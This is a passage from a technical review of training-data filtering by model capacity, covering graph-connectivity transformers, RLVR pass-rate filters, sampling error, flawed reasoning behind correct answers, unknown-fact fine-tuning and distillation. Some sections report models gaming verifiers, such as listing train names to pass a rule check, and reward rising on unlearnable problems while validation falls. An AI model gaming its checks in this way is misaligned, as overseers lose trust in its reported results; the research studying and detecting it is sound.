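### A small share of beyond-capacity graphs

In practice a filter will let through some examples the model can't solve, particularly if the designer knows the model's limit only roughly. Ye and colleagues therefore trained disentangled transformers on mixtures of within-capacity and beyond-capacity graphs, ranging from entirely one kind to entirely the other, and tested them on two-chain graphs. The models still got every test graph right when a small share of the training graphs were beyond capacity, and continued to do so as long as the algorithmic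 share of the weights stayed above roughly 90%.

Negative weights may explain why an imperfect set of weights gave perfect results. In the theory, which requires nonnegative weights, any positive heuristic weight can give two unconnected nodes a positive score, and any such score counts as an error. The trained models had no such constraint, so negative weights could cancel a small heuristic contribution before it affects the answer.

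Ye and colleagues infer that some share of beyond-capacity *pairs* is tolerable, but they varied the share of beyond-capacity *graphs*. The two can differ greatly. In an 8-node graph made up of a five-node path and three isolated nodes, the only pair beyond a one-layer model's capacity is the two ends of the path, which accounts for 2 of the graph's 64 entries. If one training graph in ten looked like this and the rest were within capacity, only about 0.3% of all entries would be beyond capacity. The 90% figure also describes the weights after training, so a designer cannot use it to decide how many beyond-capacity graphs to allow in the training data.

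### Other evidence on connectivity

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments or a paper disputing them. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites the work and uses the same task to study a different question. It trains one attention block that runs several times in a row, and examines whether running the block more times at test time solves harder graphs.

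The shape of a graph may also matter for reasons unrelated to the cut-off. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy for models trained on grid graphs, while models trained on disconnected chains generalised poorly and their test loss kept diverging. The paper's tentative explanation is that a grid, unlike a set of disconnected chains, fits into a low-dimensional space in which connectivity is easy to read off. Chains may therefore be an unusually hard test, which makes the restricted model's success on them more impressive but also harder to generalise from.

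*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* is the closest comparison, because it also examines how the choice of training graphs affects what a transformer learns. Its graphs have one-way links that never form a loop. Each example names a start node and a goal node, and the model must output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The paper measures difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If the goal is five steps away and the longest wrong branch ends after three, the lookahead is 3.

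They built three kinds of training set:

- The "naïve" set consists of random graphs, in which the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and larger values become exponentially rarer.
- In the "star" set, several chains of equal length lead away from the start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them.
- The "balanced" set has equal numbers of examples at every lookahead, and the researchers designed its graphs so that simple heuristics would not help to solve them.

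A six-layer transformer was trained on 883 million examples of each kind, with up to 41 nodes per graph. A fourth model was trained on balanced graphs with a lookahead of at most 12. The table gives the share of correct answers on new examples, and each of the last six columns covers balanced graphs with a particular lookahead.

| Trained on | Naïve | Star | 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
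| Naïve | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Star | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Like Ye and colleagues' unrestricted model, the model trained on naïve graphs was nearly perfect on its own kind of graph and poor on others. Its accuracy fell from 0.93 at a lookahead of 4 to 0.26 at 5. It later rose to about 0.5, but random guessing would do as well at a lookahead of 20, where a 41-node graph has room for only two branches. The researchers attribute the failure to the naïve set having too few hard examples to learn from, rather than too many. The same architecture handled a lookahead of 20 after balanced training, so these examples were within its capacity.

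The remedy was therefore to add hard examples and remove useful cues. The star-trained model's training set contained long lookaheads but was not specifically designed to exclude heuristics. The model did well on balanced graphs of every lookahead but scored only 0.65 on naïve ones. Hard examples alone were evidently not enough to produce a rule that worked on all three kinds of graph.

The fourth model's cut-off was far below its limit. It was trained on lookaheads up to 12 and extended its search to 13 and 14, but its accuracy fell to 0.84 at 15 and was close to guessing at 17. Ye and colleagues' one-layer models behaved similarly when trained with a maximum diameter of 2. In both studies, leaving out difficult but solvable examples reduced what the model could do, so a low cut-off is not a safe default when a designer is unsure of the model's limit.

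To test whether the successful models were searching, the researchers altered individual attention weights and observed which changes affected the answer. They used the weights that mattered to reconstruct the computation for each input. Each node's vector stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets into larger ones, so the search range grew exponentially with the number of layers. The transformer that learned this method had the small networks that the disentangled version lacks.

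*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that, even with the balanced training set, the task became harder to learn as input graphs grew, and that adding parameters did not remove the difficulty. Letting the model write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn and reduced the number of layers needed, but the model still struggled on larger graphs. The same pattern appeared when the researchers rewrote each link as an English sentence of the form "if Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Ye and colleagues tested the effect of their filter on graphs of 8 and 20 nodes, so it remains open whether a well-chosen cut-off would suffice on graphs large enough to cause this second kind of failure.

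## How can a model's capacity be measured when no formula gives it?

Designers have no formula like the 3^L limit on graph connectivity for working out which problems are within a large language model's capacity. Instead, they usually let the model attempt each problem several times and keep those it solves sometimes but not always. This gives a rough estimate of what the model can get right, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model used the intended rule, because guesses and shortcuts also count as successes. A stricter test changes the problem so that the shortcut fails, but designers can build one only if they have some idea what the shortcut is.

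### Pass-rate filtering

Most published procedures come from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In this kind of training, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards the attempt if the answer matches a reference. A typical filter works as follows:

1. Collect problems with reference answers.
2. Have the model attempt each problem, often 8 or 16 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
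3. Check every final answer and compute the problem's pass rate.
4. Keep the problems whose pass rate falls within a chosen band.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the company Mistral, describes how the developers filtered mathematics problems by difficulty. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the model and removed the problems it never solved or solved too often.

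Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe a more elaborate procedure for a small reasoning model built by the company Zyphra. For the first stage of reinforcement learning, they kept 84,604 mathematics problems and puzzles with an earlier pass rate of at most 0.75, most of them well below that. They state no lower limit, but during training the model attempts each problem 16 times, and the training method skips any problem on which all 16 attempts get the same mark.

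The next stage adjusts the difficulty of problems instead of selecting them. It uses 400 puzzle generators, each with a difficulty setting *d*. Before training, Washbourne and colleagues search for the setting at which the model succeeds half the time. They assume that the pass rate falls along an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = 1 / (1 + e^((d − μ)/s))

Here μ is the setting at which the pass rate is 0.5, and *s* controls how gradually the rate falls as the setting rises. Each group of attempts refines the estimates of both. If μ is 10 and *s* is 2, the model should solve 88% of puzzles at setting 6 and 12% at setting 14. During training, the setting rises by one when more than 70% of a group of attempts succeed and falls by one when none do.

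For these puzzles, μ is the closest practical equivalent to the connectivity model's limit. It pools attempts at many settings, so it doesn't depend on a few attempts at a single problem. But it requires a generator with adjustable difficulty, which most collections of problems lack. The model's score on the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 68.3% to 89.1% over all stages of reinforcement learning. Washbourne and colleagues don't report what each stage contributed, so the effect of the filtering is unknown.

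Developers use these filters to save computation, not to prevent shortcuts. RLVR learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, so problems that the model always or never solves contribute little. The filters therefore remove easy problems, which a within-capacity restriction would keep. Only the minimum success rate resembles such a restriction, and it is looser. If a filter removes only never-solved problems, one success in 16 attempts is enough for a problem to pass, whereas demonstrated capacity means solving it reliably.

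### Sampling error

A pass rate based on 16 attempts is least informative near zero, where the filter's cutoff for capacity lies. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.95^16, or about 44%, so the filter would discard nearly half of such problems. The table shows how this chance depends on the true pass rate and the number of attempts.

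| True pass rate | All 8 attempts fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | below 0.1% |

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. That many attempts takes a lot of computation for models that reason at length. The median response in ZAYA1-8B's first stage was about 17,600 tokens (word fragments). At that length, 16 attempts at every problem in the set would produce roughly 24 billion tokens, and 59 attempts about 88 billion. Retesting only the problems with no successes in the first 16 attempts would take less computation. After another 48 attempts, the chance of missing a problem with a 5% success rate falls to about 4%.

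Errors at the upper limit matter less for preventing shortcuts. With 16 attempts and a maximum pass rate of 0.75, a problem with a true pass rate of 80% has about a 40% chance of staying in the training set, but it does not encourage shortcuts if the model solves it properly.

The pass rate also depends on the test conditions. When Washbourne and colleagues filtered their data again between stages, they allowed shorter responses than in training. A model could fail a problem under that limit just because the solution was too long to fit.

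The program that checks the answers can also distort the result. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compares four checkers on correct answers written in different but equivalent forms, such as a fraction and its decimal. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers. One also accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, because it allowed larger errors for larger numbers.

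A pass rate of zero doesn't establish that the intended rule is too hard for the model, because the problem itself may be unsuitable. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) recommends removing problems that even a strong model always fails, since these are often ambiguous, wrongly labelled or dependent on outside tools.

### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

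Extra attempts make a filter less likely to discard a solvable problem, but more likely to keep one the model can only guess. On a question with four options, a model that guesses randomly has a 99% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and its pass rate of about 25% falls inside the usual band. *Magistral* rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones, which makes guessing harder. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 16 random guesses would include the right one only 1.6% of the time, but 1,024 guesses would include it 64% of the time.

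A shortcut can be harder to detect than guessing because it may succeed on every attempt. For example, a model that relies on node degrees to predict whether two nodes are connected gets most pairs in a random graph right, even on repeated tests. Its pass rate would suggest that these graphs are within its capacity, so a filter would keep the examples on which the shortcut works.

One response is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a measure called CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The ordinary measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of *K* attempts reaches the right answer. If a model makes *G* attempts and *C* of them are right, the estimate is

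Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

where "*a* choose *b*" is the number of ways to pick *b* attempts out of *a*. CoT-Pass@K replaces *C* with *D*, the number of attempts with both a right answer and correct, complete reasoning. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts reach the right answer, but only one of them reasons correctly. Pass@4 is then 73%, and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%. When *K* is 1, the two measures are simply *C*/*G* and *D*/*G*, so a designer could use *D*/*G* as a stricter pass rate.

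Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, with a version trained further with RLVR, using five sets of problems and up to 1,024 attempts. A smaller reasoning model judged each solution several times. The researchers applied three alternative rules for counting the reasoning as correct, requiring at least one, a majority, or all of the judgements to be favourable.

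The original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K as *K* grew, and even overtook it. The trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every *K* on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The researchers read some solutions themselves and found that the original model had often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets and disappeared on one that included many physics problems.

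Wen and colleagues also repeated the RLVR training to see how the reasoning changed. They classed a training problem as easy if the original model had solved it at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 training steps, pass rates on the easy problems were mostly close to 1, but a substantial share of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. A filter based on pass rates would have counted those problems as mastered.

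The stricter measure also has weaknesses. The judge sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same solution, and the researchers could check only a small sample by hand. Even when the written reasoning is correct, it may not be what produced the answer. Requiring correct reasoning also lowers the rate the designer must estimate. If a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time but reasons correctly in only a quarter of those cases, the relevant rate is 5%, and there is a 44% chance that 16 attempts will include no correctly reasoned solution.

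### Problems that stay unlearned

A model may not learn to solve a problem reliably even after solving it repeatedly during training. Chen, He and Zhao trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights on mathematics problems (*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, ICML 2026). They called a problem hard if the model initially solved it in fewer than 10% of attempts. Once performance on separate validation problems had levelled off, they sampled 32 answers to each problem. They called a hard problem "unlearnable" if fewer than 10% of those answers were correct, even though the model had produced at least one correct attempt in training.

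Each model was trained three times, and a problem counted as learnable or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed. The table gives percentages of the hard problems. The remaining problems had correct attempts in every run but changed category between runs.

| Hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 25.6 | 14.2 | 31.6 |
| Unlearnable | 30.2 | 16.7 | 21.9 |
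| No correct attempt in at least one run | 23.5 | 47.2 | 37.7 |

Between 41% and 54% of the problems consistently classed as learnable or unlearnable across runs were unlearnable. A shortage of correct attempts to learn from does not fully explain why. Chen and colleagues drew extra attempts and reused earlier correct ones, so that each problem contributed exactly one correct and seven incorrect attempts to an update. The learnable problems improved more slowly, but the gap between them and the unlearnable problems remained. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model did not close the gap, nor did training on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 attempts each.

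The reasoning behind correct answers was often unsound. Chen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, grade the reasoning behind correct answers to 100 problems from each group. It gave lower grades to the reasoning on unlearnable problems, and the gap widened during training. One problem asked for the volume of a region in which all three coordinates are at least zero. The model described a flat square, gave two of its corners negative coordinates, and multiplied its area of 256 by an unjustified factor of one eighth to get the correct answer, 32.

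The gradients from correct attempts at unlearnable problems also had little in common with those from other problems, so training on other problems did little to help with these. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models represent the unlearnable problems badly in the first place. The evidence fits this conclusion but is mostly correlational. They also note that when training continued for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while validation performance fell. The model had plausibly found a way to produce those answers that did not generalise.

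Given these results, a single success is weak evidence that a problem is within a model's capacity. Raising the minimum pass rate to 10% would exclude the unlearnable problems, but also all the learnable ones, since both groups start below it. The probability the model assigns to correct solutions wouldn't separate the groups either, because Chen and colleagues found similar probabilities in both. The experiments cover only small models and mathematics, and the 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the proportions could be quite different with larger models, other subjects or another threshold.

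### Measuring once or repeatedly

A measurement made before training goes out of date because the set of learnable problems changes as the model improves. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) began training with 42,000 mathematics problems. By the end of the second stage, the model's attempts were all correct on more than 70% of the problems in a batch, so the developers filtered the set by difficulty for the first time and continued with 17,300 harder problems.

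A single measurement of capacity before training can allow for some improvement during training. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) ran the model 8 times on each problem before reinforcement learning, removed the problems it always solved, and kept only some of those it never solved. This allows for problems that become solvable later and for those the model failed all 8 times by chance, but it also keeps some that are beyond the model's capacity.

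*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes measuring capacity repeatedly during training. After each *epoch*, or pass through the training problems, the developers removed those that the model had solved on all or none of its attempts. Each hard problem they removed had a 10% chance of returning, since the model might have learned to solve it in the meantime. The procedure uses attempts that training produces anyway, so it needs little extra computation. It also brings back some problems that were removed only because the model had failed them by chance.

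Some developers measure difficulty with a different model, but the result then describes that model's capacity. The *Magistral* developers first graded their problems with an older model, Mistral Large 2, and trained a 24-billion-weight model on the problems that passed. They then used this stronger model to grade the entire original collection again, because they thought the weaker model alone could misjudge difficult but valuable problems. A proxy stronger than the model in training would cause the opposite error, approving problems that the model cannot yet solve. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes such a filter in its comparisons, with a 7-billion-weight model judging problems for one of 3 billion.

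When training data is restricted to examples within a model's capacity, measuring that capacity repeatedly is better in principle than measuring it once, because a fixed limit would keep excluding problems after the model had become able to solve them. But repeated measurement doesn't correct for shortcuts. If the model learns one during training, its pass rates rise, and so does its estimated capacity.

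### Altering the problem so that the shortcut fails

A stricter test is to give the model versions of a problem on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different results, and to count the problem as within capacity only if the model solves all of them. The five-node path and its cut version form such a pair, because a model that uses only the degrees of the two end nodes must get one of them wrong.

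*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) applies a similar idea to puzzles in which the model must work out what distinguishes eastbound trains from the rest. The intended answer might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, which fits all the examples and passes an ordinary check. Renaming the trains and checking the same answer again reveals this, because the list of names fails while the rule about red cars still works.

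This version of the test takes little computation, because the model answers only once and the program checks the answer twice. When the answer is a number or a yes or no, the model has to attempt every variant of the problem separately, so sixteen attempts at each of four variants make 64 attempts per problem. Allowing one attempt at each variant and requiring all four to be correct would save computation, but it would penalise a capable model that makes occasional mistakes. A model that gets each variant right 80% of the time will get all four right only 41% of the time. Setting a minimum pass rate for each variant is fairer, but it requires all 64 attempts.

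The variants also need correct reference answers and should test the same ability, which is hard to guarantee outside artificial tasks. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write five similar problems for each unlearnable one, and used a second model to check the answers. The model in training could learn the new problems without making much progress on the originals. Solving a problem that a person would consider equivalent may therefore be weak evidence that the model can solve the original.

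Some tasks have no suitable variant. Rewriting a fake news story in newswire style would expose a classifier that relies on style, but the text would still lack the evidence that the intended rule needs. Essays and open-ended advice are also difficult because they usually have no reference answer to check against.

Even a well-built variant rules out only the shortcuts that it breaks. A model could pass the test with the cut path by checking whether the five-node graph has at least four links. It would then wrongly classify a graph made of a triangle and a separate linked pair as connected, because that graph also has four links.

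## Does the restriction help when language models are fine-tuned on text?

Leaving out facts that a language model cannot already recall helps when fine-tuning runs for a long time, but makes almost no difference when training stops at the right moment. The benefit may have little to do with shortcuts, since recent experiments trace much of the damage from training on unfamiliar facts to interference between similar names. The evidence on worked solutions to mathematics problems is weaker, because it concerns accuracy alone and later experiments only partly support it.

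### A guess that fits every unknown question

Language models acquire most of their factual knowledge in *pre-training*, when they learn to predict large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then show the model questions with the answers it should give, and some of those answers contain facts it had not learned. John Schulman and other researchers suspected that such examples teach a model to *hallucinate*, or state plausible falsehoods. The model cannot recall the answer, so training rewards it for producing something that sounds like one.

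Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this suspicion into a testable hypothesis. On unfamiliar examples, they argue, a model can still lower its loss with a "blind guess", a single distribution of answers that it uses for every unfamiliar question:

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, answerᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples

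With the usual loss, −log *p*, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. If the answers A, B, C and D are equally common, the guess has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, per example. If half the answers are B and half are C, its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Like the degree rule on graphs, the guess ignores the details of the question but lowers the loss on examples where the intended rule cannot.

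The resemblance is only an analogy, because the simplified graph model cannot exceed its limit however long it trains, whereas a language model can usually memorise a new fact if it sees the fact often enough. A fact the model does not know is therefore beyond its demonstrated capacity, but not necessarily beyond its expressive capacity. No one has proved, either, that a language model's weights divide into one part used for recall and another used for guessing.

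Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, using a multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and a set of trivia questions (TriviaQA). To measure how unfamiliar each question was, they showed the pre-trained model a few solved examples followed by the question. Unfamiliarity was −log of the probability the model gave the right option on the exam, and the number of wrong answers in 12 attempts on trivia.

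They then fine-tuned two models on exam questions. In the first model's training set, the four options were equally common as answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the second's, the familiar questions stayed balanced, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over all four options, and the second's an even split between B and C. The unfamiliar training examples had determined how the models guessed. These experiments changed the answers to unfamiliar examples instead of deleting the examples, so they don't show how a model behaves when it is trained without them.

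### Filtering out unknown facts

The main test of deletion comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and Google's PaLM 2-S model. For each question, they wrote 10 prompts with different solved examples. They collected one answer per prompt with randomness switched off and 16 with it switched on, or 170 in all, and sorted the questions into four categories:

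- *HighlyKnown*: every answer without randomness is right (24% of questions).
- *MaybeKnown*: some of those answers are right (23%).
- *WeaklyKnown*: none of those answers is right, but at least one random answer is (17%).
- *Unknown*: all 170 answers are wrong (36%).

Sampling error is less of a problem with so many attempts than in a filter based on 16. After fine-tuning, models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, which suggests that the category contains few facts the model could recall.

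Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of Unknown examples. The test questions covered different facts from the training set, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training. A larger Unknown share lowered test accuracy, but this could have been because the model had fewer useful examples. To check, they deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. Deletion made almost no difference if they stopped training when accuracy on separate validation questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. After 50 passes, the model trained on the filtered data did clearly better, and its advantage grew with the share of Unknown examples in the original set.

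The reason for this pattern is that the model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly. At the best stopping point, it gave the right answer to most of the Known training examples but only a few Unknown ones. A regression over many training runs summarises the relationship, with accuracy in per cent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (share of the training set that is Known and learned) − 8.3 · (share that is Unknown and learned)

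If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of it should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In one such run, accuracy did fall from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The effect also appeared on kinds of question absent from training, though with smaller coefficients (3.2 and −3.0).

In another experiment, each model trained on a single category, with the number of examples held constant. Each table entry gives accuracy at the best stopping point, then accuracy after 50 passes, separated by a slash.

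| Fine-tuned only on | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 / 40.0 | 98.7 / 98.4 | 60.1 / 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 / 43.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 | 69.9 / 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 73.5 | 59.2 / 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 / 25.8 | 95.6 / 55.8 | 52.9 / 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 / 41.8 | 98.0 / 95.5 | 67.6 / 61.7 |

After long training on Unknown facts alone, the model lost over 40% of the answers it had previously given most reliably. Training on HighlyKnown facts, which look safest, gave a score about three points lower than training on MaybeKnown facts, because the model did worse on facts it could recall only some of the time. Ye and colleagues' one-layer graph models also did best when training included examples at the limit of their capacity. The cut-off for facts should therefore not be too strict, but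 WeaklyKnown examples, which most pass-rate filters would keep, did some harm in long training.

These results come from one model and from short answers that a program can check. A long answer may mix known and unknown facts, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that their sorting method would need changes to handle this.

### A habit of guessing, or interference?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in three newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. When the smallest model was trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. A model trained only on known facts ended at 95.8%, so deleting the unknown facts again prevented the loss. However, the paper's other experiments cast doubt on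 the shortcut explanation.

They compared three possible causes. If training teaches a general habit of answering without grounds, any unknown fact should do harm. If the model runs out of room to store facts, harm should spread evenly as the number of facts grows. If new facts disturb the stored representations of similar ones, harm should depend on how similar the new facts are to those already stored. To tell these causes apart, they taught models to match invented places with real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

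The models learned every new fact, whether the places had name-like labels or random codes. With a million name-like labels, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak, compared with at most 4 points for random codes at any scale. Two intermediate kinds of label were names with some pieces replaced by random characters. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 for the intermediate labels less similar to real names, 7.2 for the more similar ones, and 10.3 for name-like labels.

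Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has a vector, called its key, and learning a new fact shifts the scores for an existing subject in proportion to the overlap between the two keys:

change in the score of answer *y* for an old subject = (learning rate) · (similarity of *y* to the new answer, relative to the average prediction) · (overlap of the old and new keys)

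Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, but the scores for Milan change little if the new place has a random code. The model loses a stored fact when a competing answer's score overtakes the right answer's, so it is less likely to lose facts it held by a wide margin.

This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't fully rule out a habit of guessing. A model trained on random codes might learn to guess only for random codes, which would leave its answers about real cities intact. The two studies also measure different harms, since Kang and colleagues examine what a model answers when it doesn't know, whereas Kaplan and colleagues count the known facts it loses. A model could guess on every unknown question without losing any known fact, and its accuracy would hardly change. Blind guessing therefore plausibly explains how models answer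 unfamiliar questions, while interference better explains forgetting.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found an effect closer to a shortcut. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university subject and university, and taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. When every question about one attribute was about people the model hadn't been taught about, its accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world facts fell by less.

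In these models, the attention score that links the answer to the person's name also fell. The model relied more on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone and so can only indicate which answers are common for that type of question. Adding a loss term that kept the attention layers' output close to its earlier state reduced the errors on the affected attribute and on real-world facts. This suggests that the change in attention contributed to the errors, although the constraint also limits how far training can change the model in other ways.

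The distribution of unknown facts mattered more than their total share. When some questions about an attribute still concerned known people, accuracy fell slowly at first as unknown people replaced known ones. When Dang and colleagues removed the remaining known people, even a few unknown ones did severe damage. Known examples resemble disconnected graphs in that the shortcut, here a rule that ignores the name, gets them wrong.

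Full deletion may therefore be unnecessary. In a deliberately bad case, Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown people only, then on known people, who made up 20% of all the data. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained entirely on known people, and slightly more accurate on real-world facts. Shuffling the same examples worked less well. Even a final share of 5% known people gave much better results than shuffling.

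### Solutions suited to a small model

Developers often train small models to solve mathematics problems by *distillation*, in which a larger "teacher" model writes solutions and the small "student" learns to imitate them. The restriction could then apply to the solutions instead of the problems, because a student might be able to solve a problem but not follow its teacher's solution. Researchers use the term *capacity gap* for a loss in performance caused by a large difference between the two models.

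Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten student models on solutions to problems from the MATH collection, which has 7,500 training problems. They compared training on long solutions, which contain much checking and backtracking, to training on short ones from another model of the same size. They also compared training on solutions from a teacher model with 72 billion weights to training on solutions from one with 3 billion. The table gives some of the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

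| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights did better when fine-tuned on short solutions, while larger students did better with long ones. The Llama models showed the same pattern. The evidence on teacher size is weaker, and some of the differences are tiny. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.7 points.

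Even a small student did better when some long solutions were kept. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture with one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 when trained on short solutions alone.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) weakens these findings. It repeated the experiments with the same code and data but also tested each student before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the original comparison mostly shows which solutions harmed the student less. Configurations with fewer weight updates lost less accuracy on mathematics, so too much training may be part of the cause.

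Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points. In the comparison of larger and smaller teachers, distillation reliably helped on 11 of these tasks, and 8 of the 11 showed signs of a capacity gap. Only 2 of 10 did in the comparison of long and short solutions. When the teachers' own scores differed greatly, the stronger teacher's students did as well as the weaker teacher's or better. Most results come from single runs on small test sets, so the finding for any one task is uncertain.

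They also tested a filter that Li and colleagues had used to make their comparisons fair, which keeps only the problems both teachers solve. It lowered performance on the new tasks, where the stronger teacher's advantage came mainly from supplying more correct examples. The filter depends on the teachers' abilities, not the student's, so it isn't a within-capacity restriction. But the result shows that discarding correct solutions can reduce performance more than a better match improves it.

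These results don't establish that unsuitable solutions teach shortcuts, because both studies score final answers and neither alters the problems so that a shortcut would fail. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long solutions mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words such as "wait" and "but". A student model might be copying the language of checking without checking anything, but their tests can't distinguish that from a genuine attempt that goes wrong. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) observes that work in this area adjusts what students learn from but leaves open what their weights retain.

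### Text that the model could have written

A different restriction is to train only on text to which the model assigns high probability. Such text produces small gradients, so training on it should change the model less and preserve more of its existing behaviour. The simplest way to get such text is to sample it from the model.

One comparison by Li and colleagues directly tests whether familiar wording helps, because their 3-billion-weight teacher was the same model as one of the students. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 39.4 when trained on its own correct solutions and 39.7 when it learned from the 72-billion-weight teacher, so familiar wording gave it no overall advantage. Training on its own solutions led to a higher score on the MATH test (60.3 against 57.5) but a lower one on a set of 40 competition problems (27.5 against 35.0).

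The results for factual accuracy are more favourable to the restriction. In a 2024 experiment cited by Gekhman and colleagues, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text from either a pre-trained model or a version of it that could consult retrieved documents. The text written with documents made the fine-tuned model less factual, presumably because it contained facts that were new to the model.

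Kang and colleagues found a similar benefit in training a *reward model*, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. They built one reward model from Llama 2 7B using Llama's own answers, and another using answers from GPT-3.5, a stronger model. They scored both sets of answers using an automatic fact check. They then used each reward model to train Llama to write short biographies and plot summaries. The table shows the share of true statements in those biographies and summaries.

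| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama's own answers | 64% | 80% |

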